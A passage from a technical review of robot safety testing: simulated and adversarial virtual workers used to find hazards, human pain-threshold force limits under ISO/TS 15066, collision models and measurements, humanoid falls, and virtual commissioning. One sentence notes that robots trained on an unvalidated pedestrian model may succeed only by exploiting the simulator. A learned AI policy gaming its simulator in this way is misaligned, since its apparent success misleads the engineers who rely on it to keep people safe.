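- reactions to the robot, such as backing away or reaching past it

Most of the models below leave out attention or reduce it to a reaction delay. A simulator with time steps of a tenth of a second could also miss a brief contact, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed that an international safety standard assumes, covers 16 cm in that time.

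### Where the motion comes from

| Method | Source of the motion | Main weakness in a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted motion | A programmer sets the actions and their timing | Covers only behavior that somebody thought of |
| Recorded motion | Motion capture of a real person | The recording doesn't react to the robot |
| Crowd model | Rules for speed, spacing and avoidance | Often treats people as disks without arms or tasks |
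| Learned behavior model | A neural network trained on human data | Can behave in ways that people would not |
| Virtual reality | A real person who sees a simulated robot | Few participants, and no real danger |

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) animates its simulated person with one recorded clip of somebody walking to a table and using a wrench. The program shifts the clip by up to 20 cm in each direction and delays its start by up to a second, so that the robot can't memorize it. But the person reaches for the wrench even if the robot's arm is in the way. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) offers eight tasks, each with its own set of recorded movements.

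### A virtual worker that provokes accidents

In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) used a search program to control the worker. They planted three flaws in a simulated factory cell, including a laser scanner zone that was too narrow. Two versions of the search found the resulting hazards in 57 of 60 runs, while random actions found them in 14 of 30.

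*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) develops the idea further. Every 0.2 seconds, the program picks one of six walking motions and one of six upper-body motions for the simulated worker, such as turning left while bending forward. A run has eight of these choices, which allows about 2.8 trillion sequences. Choosing arm movements as well would make the search far larger, so the program instead checks at each step whether any arm position would let the worker reach the robot without passing through a barrier.

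After each run, the program scores how dangerous the situation became, then repeats promising actions more often while still trying new ones. A run counts as unsafe if the worker can touch the robot while it is moving fast enough to exceed the force limit for the body part that makes contact.

People who had not worked on the method designed six workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. The researchers ran each search ten times per workplace, with up to 320 attempts per run:

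| Workplace | Hazard | Average attempts, guided / random | Runs that missed it, guided / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with a feed opening | The worker can reach the robot through the opening | 16 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Sensor mat in front of a cell | The worker can walk around the mat and reach behind the fence | 132 / 203 | 1 / 4 |
| Scanner that slows the robot | The lower speed is safe for arms but not for the head | 83 / 116 | 0 / 1 |
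| Light curtain | The worker can reach part of the robot before it has slowed enough | 15 / 29 | 0 / 0 |
| Two robots with separate scanners | The worker stops one robot and reaches toward the other | 69 / 174 | 0 / 2 |
| Robot carrying a heavy part | The speed limit ignores the weight of the part | 25 / 71 | 0 / 0 |

The guided search was faster in all six workplaces, although for the head collision the difference was well within the variation between runs. It missed once because it settled on a way to touch the robot that stayed below the force limit. Because the researchers planted every flaw, these results don't show how many hazards the search would find or miss in a cell that engineers believe is safe.

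The method can also raise false alarms. It estimates collision force from the robot's speed but ignores its direction, so it flags contacts in which the robot is moving away. A person therefore has to replay each case and decide whether it is realistic.

### Mistakes in the order of work

A worker can also cause an accident by doing ordinary things in the wrong order. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) simulated a worker who supplies parts to a robot arm while a driverless cart takes finished parts away. The expected sequence is to walk to the storage station, pick up a part, wait for the cart to pass, walk back, put down the part and wait again.

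Four possible actions in six positions give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The program tracks where the worker and the part are, and keeps only the 266 sequences that are possible. For example, it rejects any sequence in which the worker puts down a part they aren't holding.

The program then counts how many basic errors separate each sequence from the expected one. An error can be an added action, a missing action, a wrong action or two neighboring actions in the wrong order. The program simulates sequences with the fewest errors first, on the assumption that workers are more likely to make one mistake than four. It gives each simulated sequence a risk score r:

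- r = 0 if the robot is moving slower than 250 mm/s
- r = e^(−d) if it is faster and d meters from the worker
- r = F/F_max + 1 if it is faster and touching the worker

F is the estimated collision force and F_max is the limit for that part of the body. At 0.5 m/s, a robot scores 0.37 from 1 m away and 0.90 from 10 cm away. A contact at 80% of the force limit scores 1.8. The program keeps the highest score from each run, and the researchers treated anything above 1.7 as hazardous. The score misses some hazards, because a slow robot that crushes a hand against a table would score zero.

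Finally, the program takes the riskiest sequences and varies the worker's walking speed and where the worker puts the part, to find more dangerous versions. With 500 simulations, it found 34 hazardous sequences on average, while random choice among the 266 found 27. With 300 simulations, both found about 17, but the program's were closer to the expected sequence (2.6 errors on average instead of 3.0). Five hundred simulations were enough to try all 266 sequences once and still refine the riskiest.

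A later study, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022), first used an abstract model to list behaviors that might be unsafe, then simulated them in detail. In the more complicated of two workplaces, both models showed the same 44 hazardous behaviors. The abstract model also flagged 39 that the simulation did not confirm, and missed 11 that a separate search in the simulator found. In some of those 11, the worker bent over the workpiece, pressed the start button with an elbow and was hit on the head by the robot. The abstract model missed these cases because it did not represent the worker's elbow. Huck and colleagues point out that a detailed simulation may also differ from a real workplace, but they did not test this on a physical robot.

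### Simulated people around learned policies

The search for mistakes in the order of work assumes that the robot always responds the same way to the same human action. That is reasonable for a preprogrammed factory robot, but a learned policy may respond differently if the lighting or the worker's clothing changes. Testing such a policy requires a simulated person who looks realistic as well as moves realistically.

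*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) animates human figures with motion-capture recordings while learned policies control a robot arm. Across 37 tasks, the simulated person signals what to do, completes part of the job, gets in the way or works nearby. The timing is scripted, although some interruptions start when the gripper nears a particular object.

The most successful of four learned policies, π0, completed 19% of episodes without touching the person and collided with the person in 21%. Another, ACT, collided in only 10% of episodes but also completed only 10%. The researchers also tested two hand-written controllers that knew where every object was. The one that also received the person's position and actions completed 99% of episodes without a collision, while the other collided in 30%, so handling objects well was not enough to keep the person safe.

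They tried one group of tasks with a real person and a real robot arm. When the person did part of the job, a policy trained with simulated people succeeded in 10 of 30 trials, compared with 4 of 30 for one trained without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the person interrupted, both policies failed every time. The setup could not measure the distance between person and robot precisely, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulated collision rates are realistic.

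Other projects generate the behavior as well as the motion. For *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the scenario and another model generates the person's movements. Only 786 of 2,000 generated trajectories passed automatic and human checks for problems such as bodies passing through objects. The best policies succeeded in about half the tasks where a person gave instructions or helped, but in only 10% of those where a person intruded. The intruder's disruptions follow the same schedule for every policy to keep the comparison fair, so the intruder doesn't adapt to the robot's actions. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

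*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to vary the pedestrians around a delivery-style mobile robot. The researchers gave the model 600 invented personal profiles and asked how each person would respond to eight encounters with a robot. Fixed formulas turned the answers into walking speed, preferred distance, reaction delay and four other settings. The researchers then compared three ways of steering the robot, including one in which it pulls aside early and waits.

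For 202 of the profiles, they changed only how much of a hurry the person was in. This reversed 22.4% of the comparisons between steering methods on average pedestrian delay, but only 8.6% on the robot's travel time. A test with one kind of pedestrian can therefore favor a method that would delay other kinds of pedestrians more. But nobody has fitted these simulated pedestrians to the observed behavior of real people, so the results don't show which method is best on a real sidewalk.

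There are also general reasons to distrust language models as stand-ins for people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed such simulations in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* and found that they differed significantly from real behavior. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) notes that models can react strongly to small changes that would hardly affect a person's response, and uses human data to correct its own model.

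### Real people in virtual settings

Testers can avoid modeling people's decisions by asking real people to interact with a simulated robot. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, tested whether people behave the same way in virtual and real settings. Twenty-eight participants guarded computer servers in two buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half did this in real buildings and half in a copy on a computer screen.

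Performance and trust scores did not differ significantly, although with 14 people per group the study could reliably detect only large differences. The groups did describe their work differently. Those in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". Those at a screen more often patrolled and described the robots as assistants. They also reported more mental effort and less physical effort. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person was in, so the comments are weaker evidence of strategy than a record of where people walked. The difference is still relevant to safety tests, where people's positions matter more than their final scores.

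Dallas and colleagues summarize earlier comparisons of virtual reality and reality, which had conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality, while Plomin and colleagues found no significant difference in trust. If Li's result holds in factories, a virtual test would overestimate the usual distance between workers and robots.

*Point of View* (2026) notes that virtual reality also leaves out the robot's sound, its physical presence and the sense of risk, all of which could make people react more strongly. In that study, the virtual pedestrians walked at 0.85 m/s, about half the speed of Huck's virtual worker, to limit motion sickness. *Feel the Presence* (2026) adds that participants usually hold controllers or use hand tracking, so they feel nothing when they touch the robot.

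### Checks against observed behavior

Few studies compare simulated people with observed people near a robot. One of the clearest comparisons is in *Developing a Discrete-Event Simulator of School Shooter Behavior from VR Data* (2026), which compares 600 simulated episodes with 60 in which participants in virtual reality played an attacker while a robot was present. When the simulator included a model of how the robot affects people, it matched the averages and the spread of every outcome except those involving time. Without that model, it got the number of shots wrong. This supports including reactions to the robot, but matching averages doesn't show that individual sequences of actions are realistic, and the result may not apply to factory workers, who have very different goals.

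*Beyond Heuristics* (2026) sets out a stricter test for a narrower behavior, the way a person's hips move against the straps of a walking-assistance robot. After fitting the model to some people, the researchers test it on someone whose data they did not use. They compare the size and direction of the simulated and real hip movements, and check whether the simulated gait adapts to the robot as a real person's does.

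The choice of participants limits any check of simulated people against real ones. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), the volunteers were young men from a mechanical engineering department who already trusted robots. A model that fits them may not fit an older visitor who has never encountered a robot.

Training a robot with an unvalidated model of people can also teach it the wrong behavior. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) describes robots trained to pass a simulated pedestrian on a sidewalk. They learned to signal their intentions through their movements, but nobody had validated the model on real pedestrians, and the paper warns that the signals may not work on people. If the signals don't work, the robots' success in simulation is another case of simulator exploitation.

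### Worst-case and typical people

A simulated worker who behaves normally may cross the sensor mat every time. A million simulated shifts would then produce no accident and wouldn't reveal that the mat is too narrow. Huck's virtual worker finds the gap in about 130 attempts. Like other guided searches, though, it doesn't show how often real workers walk around the mat.

Finding a hazard doesn't require knowing its probability. In their first study, Huck and colleagues wanted to find hazards regardless of how likely they were, so they removed a part of the original search method that favored likely actions. An engineer who sees a worker reach around the mat can install a wider one.

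This reply is convincing when the repair is cheap. It is less helpful when the only remedy is to slow the robot down all day, or when the search finds more hazards than a team can fix. Then someone has to judge which hazards matter most. Counting errors ranks the hazards roughly but doesn't give their probability. Skipping a wait and picking up a part at the wrong moment may each count as one error, even if workers do the first every day and the second almost never.

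Even a good estimate of how often people take a risk can go out of date. One participant in the real buildings told Dallas and colleagues that they had relied on the robots too much at first and less later, within a session of about two hours. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) proposes that repeated encounters with an inconsiderate robot make people avoid it more. Months without an accident could have the opposite effect and lead workers to stand closer or reach past a barrier. To learn how often this happens, an employer would have to observe the same workers more than once, including after they have got used to the robot.

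## Collision simulations and measurements against injury limits

The searches with Huck's virtual worker relied on a force limit for each part of the body. Such limits let engineers judge a collision without hurting anyone, provided the limits are right and the estimated force is close to the real one.

Safety standards distinguish two kinds of contact. In a *transient* contact, the robot strikes a body part that can recoil. In a *quasi-static* contact, it clamps the body part against an object such as a table and keeps pressing. Both kinds have limits for force and for pressure, which is force divided by contact area. A clamping force of 100 N through a broad pad may be harmless to a hand, but the same force through a screw head of 0.25 cm² produces a pressure of 400 N/cm².

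### Where the limits come from

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, lists limits for 29 points on the body. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the force limit for the back of the hand as 280 N in the first half second and 140 N after that. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot installations, includes these values unchanged in its Annex M.

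Many of the limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a small block against 100 healthy adults until each reported pain. Because tissue tolerates brief loads better, the specification sets the limits for transient contacts at least twice as high as those for clamping, except on the skull and face. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, point out that only the clamping pressures come from the Mainz measurements. The limits for impacts and blunt clamping came from a literature survey and are preliminary.

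Behrens and colleagues tested 112 working-age volunteers at 28 points on the body. One device pressed slowly, while a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck a little faster each time until it hurt. For the back of the hand, they propose limits of 150 N for clamping and 250 N for impact, close to the existing limits. Across all points, the impact limit for blunt contact was 1.8 times the clamping limit on average, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so setting the impact limit at twice the clamping limit would allow too much force on some body parts.

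Most people would feel some pain at these limits, which are often described as limits for the onset of pain. Behrens and colleagues chose the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as the specification does for clamping pressure, so three-quarters of people have a lower threshold. By their fitted distribution, about four in five people would feel pain from a 280 N impact on the back of the hand. None of the volunteers suffered even a slight injury, and earlier studies suggest that bruising takes about three times as much force as pain.

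The pressure limits are less certain. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz researchers reported a pressure of 335 N/cm² but a force of only 36 N. Producing that pressure on such soft tissue should take roughly 335 N. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men and got pressures much closer to those Behrens and colleagues measured. The specification's pressure limits may therefore be too high.

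### Two masses and a spring

To predict the force of an impact, the specification replaces the robot with a mass m_R, the body part with a mass m_H, and the tissue between them with a spring of stiffness k. The robot approaches at speed v relative to the body part. Because momentum is conserved, both masses move at m_R·v/(m_R + m_H) when the spring is most compressed. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where

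μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. The spring has stored this energy as F²/(2k), so the peak force is

F = v·√(μk)

Suppose the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the hand's is 0.6 kg, and the stiffness is 75 N/mm. The reduced mass μ is then 0.566 kg, and each meter per second of impact speed produces 206 N of force, so the 280 N limit allows 1.36 m/s. If the hand is trapped and cannot recoil, its effective mass is practically infinite and μ rises to 10 kg. The 280 N limit then allows 0.32 m/s, and the 140 N limit allows 0.16 m/s.

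Posture, payload and padding change the permitted speed by very different amounts, depending on the body part. For the back, the calculation uses 40 kg, 35 N/mm and a transient limit of 420 N:

| Robot | Free hand (280 N) | Clamped hand (140 N) | Free back (420 N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture with 5 kg effective mass | 1.40 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 1.06 m/s |
| 10 kg effective mass | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 0.79 m/s |
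| 10 kg plus a 5 kg payload | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| 10 kg with a 75 N/mm pad | 1.92 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.96 m/s |

The robot's mass has little effect in a collision with a free hand, because the hand is so light that μ can never exceed 0.6 kg. It matters a good deal when the hand is clamped or the robot hits a heavy torso. The pad acts as a second spring in series, so it helps in every case until it is fully compressed.

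The specification estimates m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper therefore counts as 10 kg in every posture. A more exact value for an impact in direction u is

m_R = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where M and J are the inertia and contact terms in the physics engine's equation of motion. Zanella and colleagues calculated this for a Franka Panda arm in positions throughout its workspace. On average, the simpler estimate reduced the permitted speed by 10% for contact with the hand and 43% for the chest. But in some postures the simpler estimate is lower than the true effective mass, and the permitted speed is then too high.

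The specification also derives its formula by assuming that the two colliding bodies stick together. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls this assumption highly conservative, but Zanella and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether the bodies stick or rebound, because the peak force comes before either can happen. Their argument is convincing for an ideal spring, although real tissue also absorbs some energy as it compresses.

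### Multibody and finite-element models

A *multibody simulation* represents the robot as linked rigid parts with motors and a controller, much as the physics engines used for training do. A *finite-element model* divides skin, muscle and padding into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms.

| Model | What it calculates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two masses and a spring | Peak force from speed, mass and stiffness | Motors that keep pushing, the shape of the contact, later contacts |
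| Multibody | Force over time for a given posture and controller | Pressure within the contact area, unless another model supplies it |
| Finite-element | Pressure and deformation inside tissue and padding | Usually the rest of the robot and the person's later movement |

Finite-element models are most useful where force alone is misleading. Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011) argue in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* that criteria based on impact force or head acceleration identify severe injuries but miss bruises and cuts, so they use stress in the skin instead. But finite-element models need detailed tissue properties and a lot of computation. Behrens and colleagues started one to find the pressure at the rounded edges of their metal block, then abandoned it because their budget did not cover the work.

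### How engineers measure a collision

ISO's *Robotics* (2023), the specification known as ISO/PAS 5672, sets out how to measure forces and pressures when professional robots touch people. A typical force test goes like this:

1. Engineers identify where the robot could touch someone and which body part it would touch.
2. They fit a measuring device with a spring and a soft pad that imitate that body part. A device described in *IROS2022 collision experiment data* (2022) uses a 60 N/mm spring and a rubber pad for the calf.
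3. They put the device at the contact point and run the robot into it at its working speed.
4. They compare the peak force with the transient limit and any force that continues beyond half a second with the clamping limit.

For pressure, they add a thin sensor film to the contact surface. They also have to calibrate the sensors beforehand.

The measuring device can either recoil like a body part or stay fixed in place. A fixed device records more force than a body part that is free to recoil would experience, so engineers multiply the reading by √[m_H/(m_H + m_R)]. This factor is 0.24 in the hand example. At 1.36 m/s, the model predicts a fixed-device reading of 1,177 N, which converts to 280 N.

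The conversion depends on the robot's effective mass, and overestimating that mass is unsafe here, although it is cautious elsewhere. If the true value is 5 kg and the engineer enters 10 kg, the converted force is 27% too low. A movable device avoids this problem.

### Predicted and measured forces

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) tested the ISO/TS 15066 model on four commercial robot arms. They considered a case in which a robot pins a hand against a surface, senses the contact and backs away within half a second. One definition in the specification makes this contact quasi-static because the hand cannot recoil, but another makes it transient because the contact is short. For a UR10e arm, the calculated speed limit was 1.25 m/s if the hand could move freely and 0.28 m/s if it could not move. The researchers did not run the test at 1.25 m/s because they expected the force to exceed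 the measuring device's 500 N maximum.

They did test the slower speeds, which they had chosen so that the force would stay at or below 280 N:

| Robot | Speed | Force nearer the base | Force farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

The paper gives conflicting results for the UR10e. Moving the contact point 10 or 20 cm outward reduced the force by 21 to 32%, which the specification's fixed robot mass cannot predict. But a more exact mass did not solve the problem. For the Franka arm, it was 2.9 kg instead of 5.5 kg, which allowed a speed of 0.55 m/s, but the measured forces were 413 and 347 N. Kirschner and colleagues explain that the real force also depends on how quickly the robot detects a contact and how far it travels while braking. The two-mass model does not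 include a motor that keeps pushing, and the overestimated mass had probably compensated for some of that omission.

Kirschner and colleagues also report that the model usually overestimates the force on a person's back. This is doubtful, because the speeds they list are too low to correspond to the 420 N limit they compare against. At the Techman's listed speed of 0.46 m/s, the formula predicts about 256 N for a free back and 290 N for a clamped one. The measured forces were 443 and 354 N, so the model may have underestimated these forces too.

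They recommend measurement over calculation for this kind of contact, but measurement is slow. Finding a safe speed for one contact point and one body part took about 50 minutes, so three points and two body parts would take more than five hours. An engineer would have to repeat the measurements whenever the robot cell changed.

*Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (2026) describes a way to reduce this work. The researchers drove a KUKA iiwa 14 in four postures and at various speeds into a spring-loaded device that imitated the skull, face, neck, chest and back. They then trained models to predict the peak force. The most accurate models had typical errors of 14 to 17 N, but they used the depth of compression as an input, which nobody knows before the impact. A model that used only speed and three joint angles had a typical error of 23 N.

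That error is small next to a 280 N limit, but it is a third of the 70 N that Behrens and colleagues propose for an impact on the jaw muscle. The paper does not give the number of impacts. The researchers also split their data at random, so the test data probably included postures from the training data. The error could be larger for a new posture.

*A model-based strategy for safety assessment of a robot arm* compares a dynamic simulation with measurements at a single contact location and notes that simulation cannot cover every possible contact in the workspace. A reasonable approach is to find the worst contacts in simulation and check them with a measuring device.

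### Edges, heads and ages

A speed calculation is not enough for sharp objects. Kirschner and colleagues note that the specification covers only blunt contact and contains an instruction to avoid sharp contact altogether. A robot arm with rounded covers can still be hazardous if it holds a sharp tool such as a screwdriver.

Even for blunt objects, the effect of size is unclear. Zanella and colleagues multiply the pressure limit by the contact area to get a force limit, so doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three square blocks against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the 7 mm block, 64 N with the 14 mm block and 32 N with the 24 mm block. The 14 mm block took the most force to cause pain at all six points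 tested. The study is small and nobody has explained the result, but it is a reason not to raise a force limit just because the contact area is larger.

The head has much lower limits than the hand. For the Panda arm without a tool, Zanella and colleagues calculate a permitted speed of 0.15 m/s for contact with a face that can recoil and 0.10 m/s for one that can't. The same formula allows about 1.4 m/s for a hand that can recoil. Behrens and colleagues did not test the neck muscle, because doctors feared that an impact could damage nearby nerves, and instead estimated its limits from those of the temple.

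The pain studies also provide little evidence about children and older people. Behrens and colleagues recruited people aged 16 to 67, and Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people had lower pain thresholds. ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults from the scope of ISO 10218-2. In a home, the part of the body a robot might hit changes as well as the person's pain tolerance, because a gripper moving at the height of an adult's hand may be level with a child's face.

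### Learned policies and enforced limits

A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed path, so engineers can list its speeds and postures and measure the worst ones. A learned policy may choose a different speed, posture or grasp in every run. The fastest motion isn't necessarily the worst, because force also depends on the arm's effective mass. With the values for the back given above, an arm moving at 0.9 m/s with an effective mass of 5 kg produces 355 N, but at 0.7 m/s with 15 kg it produces 433 N, which exceeds the limit.

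Even if a policy stays below 1 m/s in 1,000 independent rollouts, the 3/n rule still allows for it to exceed that speed in up to about 0.3% of rollouts.

Collision testing is much simpler when a separate safety controller caps the robot's speed whatever the policy commands, because engineers then only need to test contacts at the cap, in the worst posture and with the heaviest payload. For a 15 kg effective mass and a hand that could get trapped, the formula gives a cap of 0.13 m/s, which would be impractical for many tasks. A camera could allow a higher cap when no one is nearby, but engineers would then have to validate the camera too.

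The limit can also apply to energy. An *energy tank* is a software budget that the controller draws on whenever it adds energy to the robot's motion. Zanella and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning policy that learned to complete its task within such a budget. They warn that the robot could still release the permitted energy suddenly, so its power may also need a limit.

A speed cap doesn't cover every hazard the policy can create. A knife held by the robot can still cut someone at a permitted speed, and the cap is too high if the policy picks up something heavier than the engineers assumed. The cap also doesn't limit how fast the person moves. If the robot moves at 1 m/s and a hand moves toward it at 0.5 m/s, the force in the first example is 309 N, although the robot is well below its permitted 1.36 m/s.

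### When a humanoid falls on someone

Stopping the motors is usually a safe response for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid that stops balancing falls over, and gravity keeps accelerating it after the safety controller has cut the power.

A rough calculation shows how far this is from the collisions that the limits were made for. Treat a humanoid of TOCABI's size, 1.8 m tall and 100 kg, as a uniform pole that tips over from its feet. After tipping through an angle θ, its top moves at

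v = √[3gL(1 − cos θ)]

where L is its height. The effective mass at the top is a third of the total, or 33 kg. At 40°, the top is 1.4 m above the floor and moving at 3.5 m/s. If it hits someone's upper back, the two-mass formula gives about 2,800 N, nearly seven times the 420 N limit. The spring would have to compress by 8 cm, which is well beyond what a linear model of tissue can represent, so the figure shows only that the impact would be severe. The pole passes the permitted speed of 0.53 m/s after tipping just 6°.

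A useful simulation of such a fall would need multibody models of both the robot and the person, because the robot may bend, grab at something or hit the person more than once. It would also need to include the floor or furniture that the person strikes afterward. The simulations described earlier recorded whether a robot fell, which is much easier to predict than where it lands and how hard. A falling robot's policy may also issue erratic commands, which would make the landing even harder to predict.

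Checking the result would require dropping a robot onto an instrumented dummy. Lucas and colleagues are working toward a dummy that can sense pain-level loads, but so far they have measured only slow pressing on the arm and hand. ISO/PAS 5672 excludes falling hazards. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

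The danger may continue after the impact. If half the robot's weight rests on a person's back, the force is 490 N, more than twice the 210 N clamping limit. An emergency stop that cuts power would leave the robot unable to get off the person.

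## Commissioning factory robot cells with digital twins

Commissioning is the stage when engineers get newly installed equipment working, and much of it is debugging software on the factory floor. In *virtual commissioning*, they test a robot cell's control programs on a simulated cell before starting the real one. The practice is older than most work on learned policies and developed around robots that repeat a fixed program.

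Companies usually call the simulated cell a digital twin, though strictly it often isn't one, because the real cell may not exist yet and so cannot send it data. Schamp, Van De Ginste and colleagues (2019) call it a digital model in *Virtual Commissioning of Industrial Control Systems*.

### One cell, step by step

In an example cell, a robot arm takes steel blanks from a conveyor and loads them into a gear-cutting machine with a sliding door. Two computers run the cell. The *programmable logic controller* (PLC) coordinates the equipment. Every few milliseconds it reads its inputs, such as the door sensor, runs its program and sets its outputs, such as the signal that opens the door. The *robot controller* runs the arm's program and turns each move instruction into a path and then into motor commands. The PLC signals the robot controller when the arm may enter the machine, and the robot controller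 signals back when the arm has left.

An *emulated controller* is software that does the job of one of these computers on an ordinary PC. Preparing the cell then goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers import the shapes of the robot, machine, conveyor and fences from design files, or scan an existing cell.
2. They define how each part moves, including the arm's joints, the door's travel and the conveyor's speed.
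3. They add simulated sensors, such as a light beam that a blank interrupts as it passes.
4. They write the robot's program on a computer, using the model. This is *offline programming*. The alternative is to stop the real robot and guide it from point to point.
5. They load the control programs into real or emulated controllers and connect these to the model.
6. They map the inputs and outputs, so that the PLC's "door open" input reads the simulated door sensor and not some other signal.
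7. They run normal cycles and look for collisions, missed signals and wasted time.
8. They inject faults, correct the programs and run everything again.
9. They repeat the tests on site with the real equipment.

*Testing and Evaluation of Virtual Commissioning* (Johansson, 2017) describes a trial on an existing cell that makes cog wheels at the truck manufacturer Scania. Johansson connected a 3D model of the cell to a simulated Siemens PLC and concluded that the method was feasible.

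In step 8, an engineer simulates faults that nobody would want to try on the real machine. The arm in the gear cell may enter only when the door is open, a rule called an *interlock*. The engineer makes the simulated "door open" sensor stick in the on position, then jams the simulated door shut. The PLC still receives the "door open" signal, so it drives the arm into the door. The engineer then adds a second sensor that detects a closed door. The new program lets the arm in only if the first sensor is on and the second is off, and raises an alarm if both are on. Finally, the engineer reruns the normal cycles to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

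Schamp and colleagues cite earlier research that found the most common fault in such software is a missing reaction to a state nobody had defined. These faults are hard to find by watching a simulated run, because a cell with 20 on/off sensors has over a million combinations of readings and the viewer can't be sure of having checked every requirement. Schamp and colleagues propose that engineers draw the permitted states and the changes allowed between them. Their software then flags any other change and saves a video of it. They demonstrated the idea on a training model of a small plant but had not yet measured how much time it saves.

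### What the model tests well and badly

| Question | Evidence from virtual commissioning |
|---|---|
| Can the arm reach every point without hitting anything? | Strong, if the real cell matches the drawings |
| Do the steps happen in the right order, and do the interlocks work? | Strong for the conditions tested, because the actual control program runs |
| How long does a cycle take? | Good with an accurate controller emulation |
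| Does the cell recover from faults? | Good, but only for faults that somebody simulated |
| Will the gripper hold the part? | Weak, because many models simply attach the part to the gripper |
| Will cables stay clear and connectors seat properly? | Weak, because bending and contact forces decide the outcome |
| Will the camera find the part? | Weak without realistic light, surfaces and sensor noise |
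| Will the cell still work after a year of wear? | None, unless somebody models the wear |

The first four answers depend mostly on geometry and logic, which engineers designed and can copy exactly. The others depend on materials and light, where the physics engines discussed earlier also have trouble. Similarly, *Closing the ‘Sim-to-Real’ gap*, from the robot manufacturer ABB, describes conventional robot simulation as accurate for reach and collisions but unable to capture changing light, reflections and misaligned parts.

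Even a test of control logic alone can give the wrong result if the simulator updates its sensors too infrequently. A blank 20 mm long on a conveyor moving at 0.5 m/s interrupts the light beam for 40 milliseconds. If the simulator updates its sensors every 50 milliseconds, the PLC may never register the blank, and an engineer could waste a day looking for an error in a correct program.

### Time saved, and the cost of the model

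The time saved by virtual commissioning is hard to measure because a company commissions each plant only once and has nothing to compare the result with. To make a comparison possible, researchers in Munich had two groups of programmers write control software for the same plant, one with virtual commissioning and one without (*Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme*, "Benefits of virtual commissioning", 2006). Schamp and colleagues report an earlier small experiment of their own, in which a 3D model cut real commissioning time by 73%. The software also did 31% better on requirements fulfilled before real commissioning began.

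Most other figures come from companies that sell the software, including Siemens, Dassault Systèmes and ABB (2026). On its page *Virtual commissioning software*, the vendor realvirtual quotes a figure from the Munich work.

| Source | Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Schamp and colleagues | 73% of real commissioning time | Small experiment |
| *Virtual commissioning software* | Up to 75% of on-site commissioning time | Munich experiment, as quoted by a vendor |
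| Siemens | Plant downtime cut from nine weeks to three | A supplier's account of work for its customer |
| Dassault Systèmes | Up to 60% of commissioning time | Manufacturer's claim |
| ABB | Up to 80% of setup and commissioning time | Manufacturer's own analysis |

These figures are less consistent than they look. They cover downtime, setup and commissioning, which are different things, and "up to" describes the best case. Realvirtual calls the Munich work a field study, but it was a controlled experiment. The Munich researchers ran it because they thought the saving on a real project could not be measured.

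The percentages for time on site also leave out the time spent on the model. According to Siemens, Volkswagen managers have to budget about six weeks to commission a production line virtually, and building the model takes about two-thirds of that. If commissioning on site would otherwise take eight weeks, a 73% reduction saves just under six, so the total work hardly changes. The company still gains, because commissioning the real line means stopping the plant, while engineers can build the model during production. For a small cell that takes a week to commission, the model may not be worth building.

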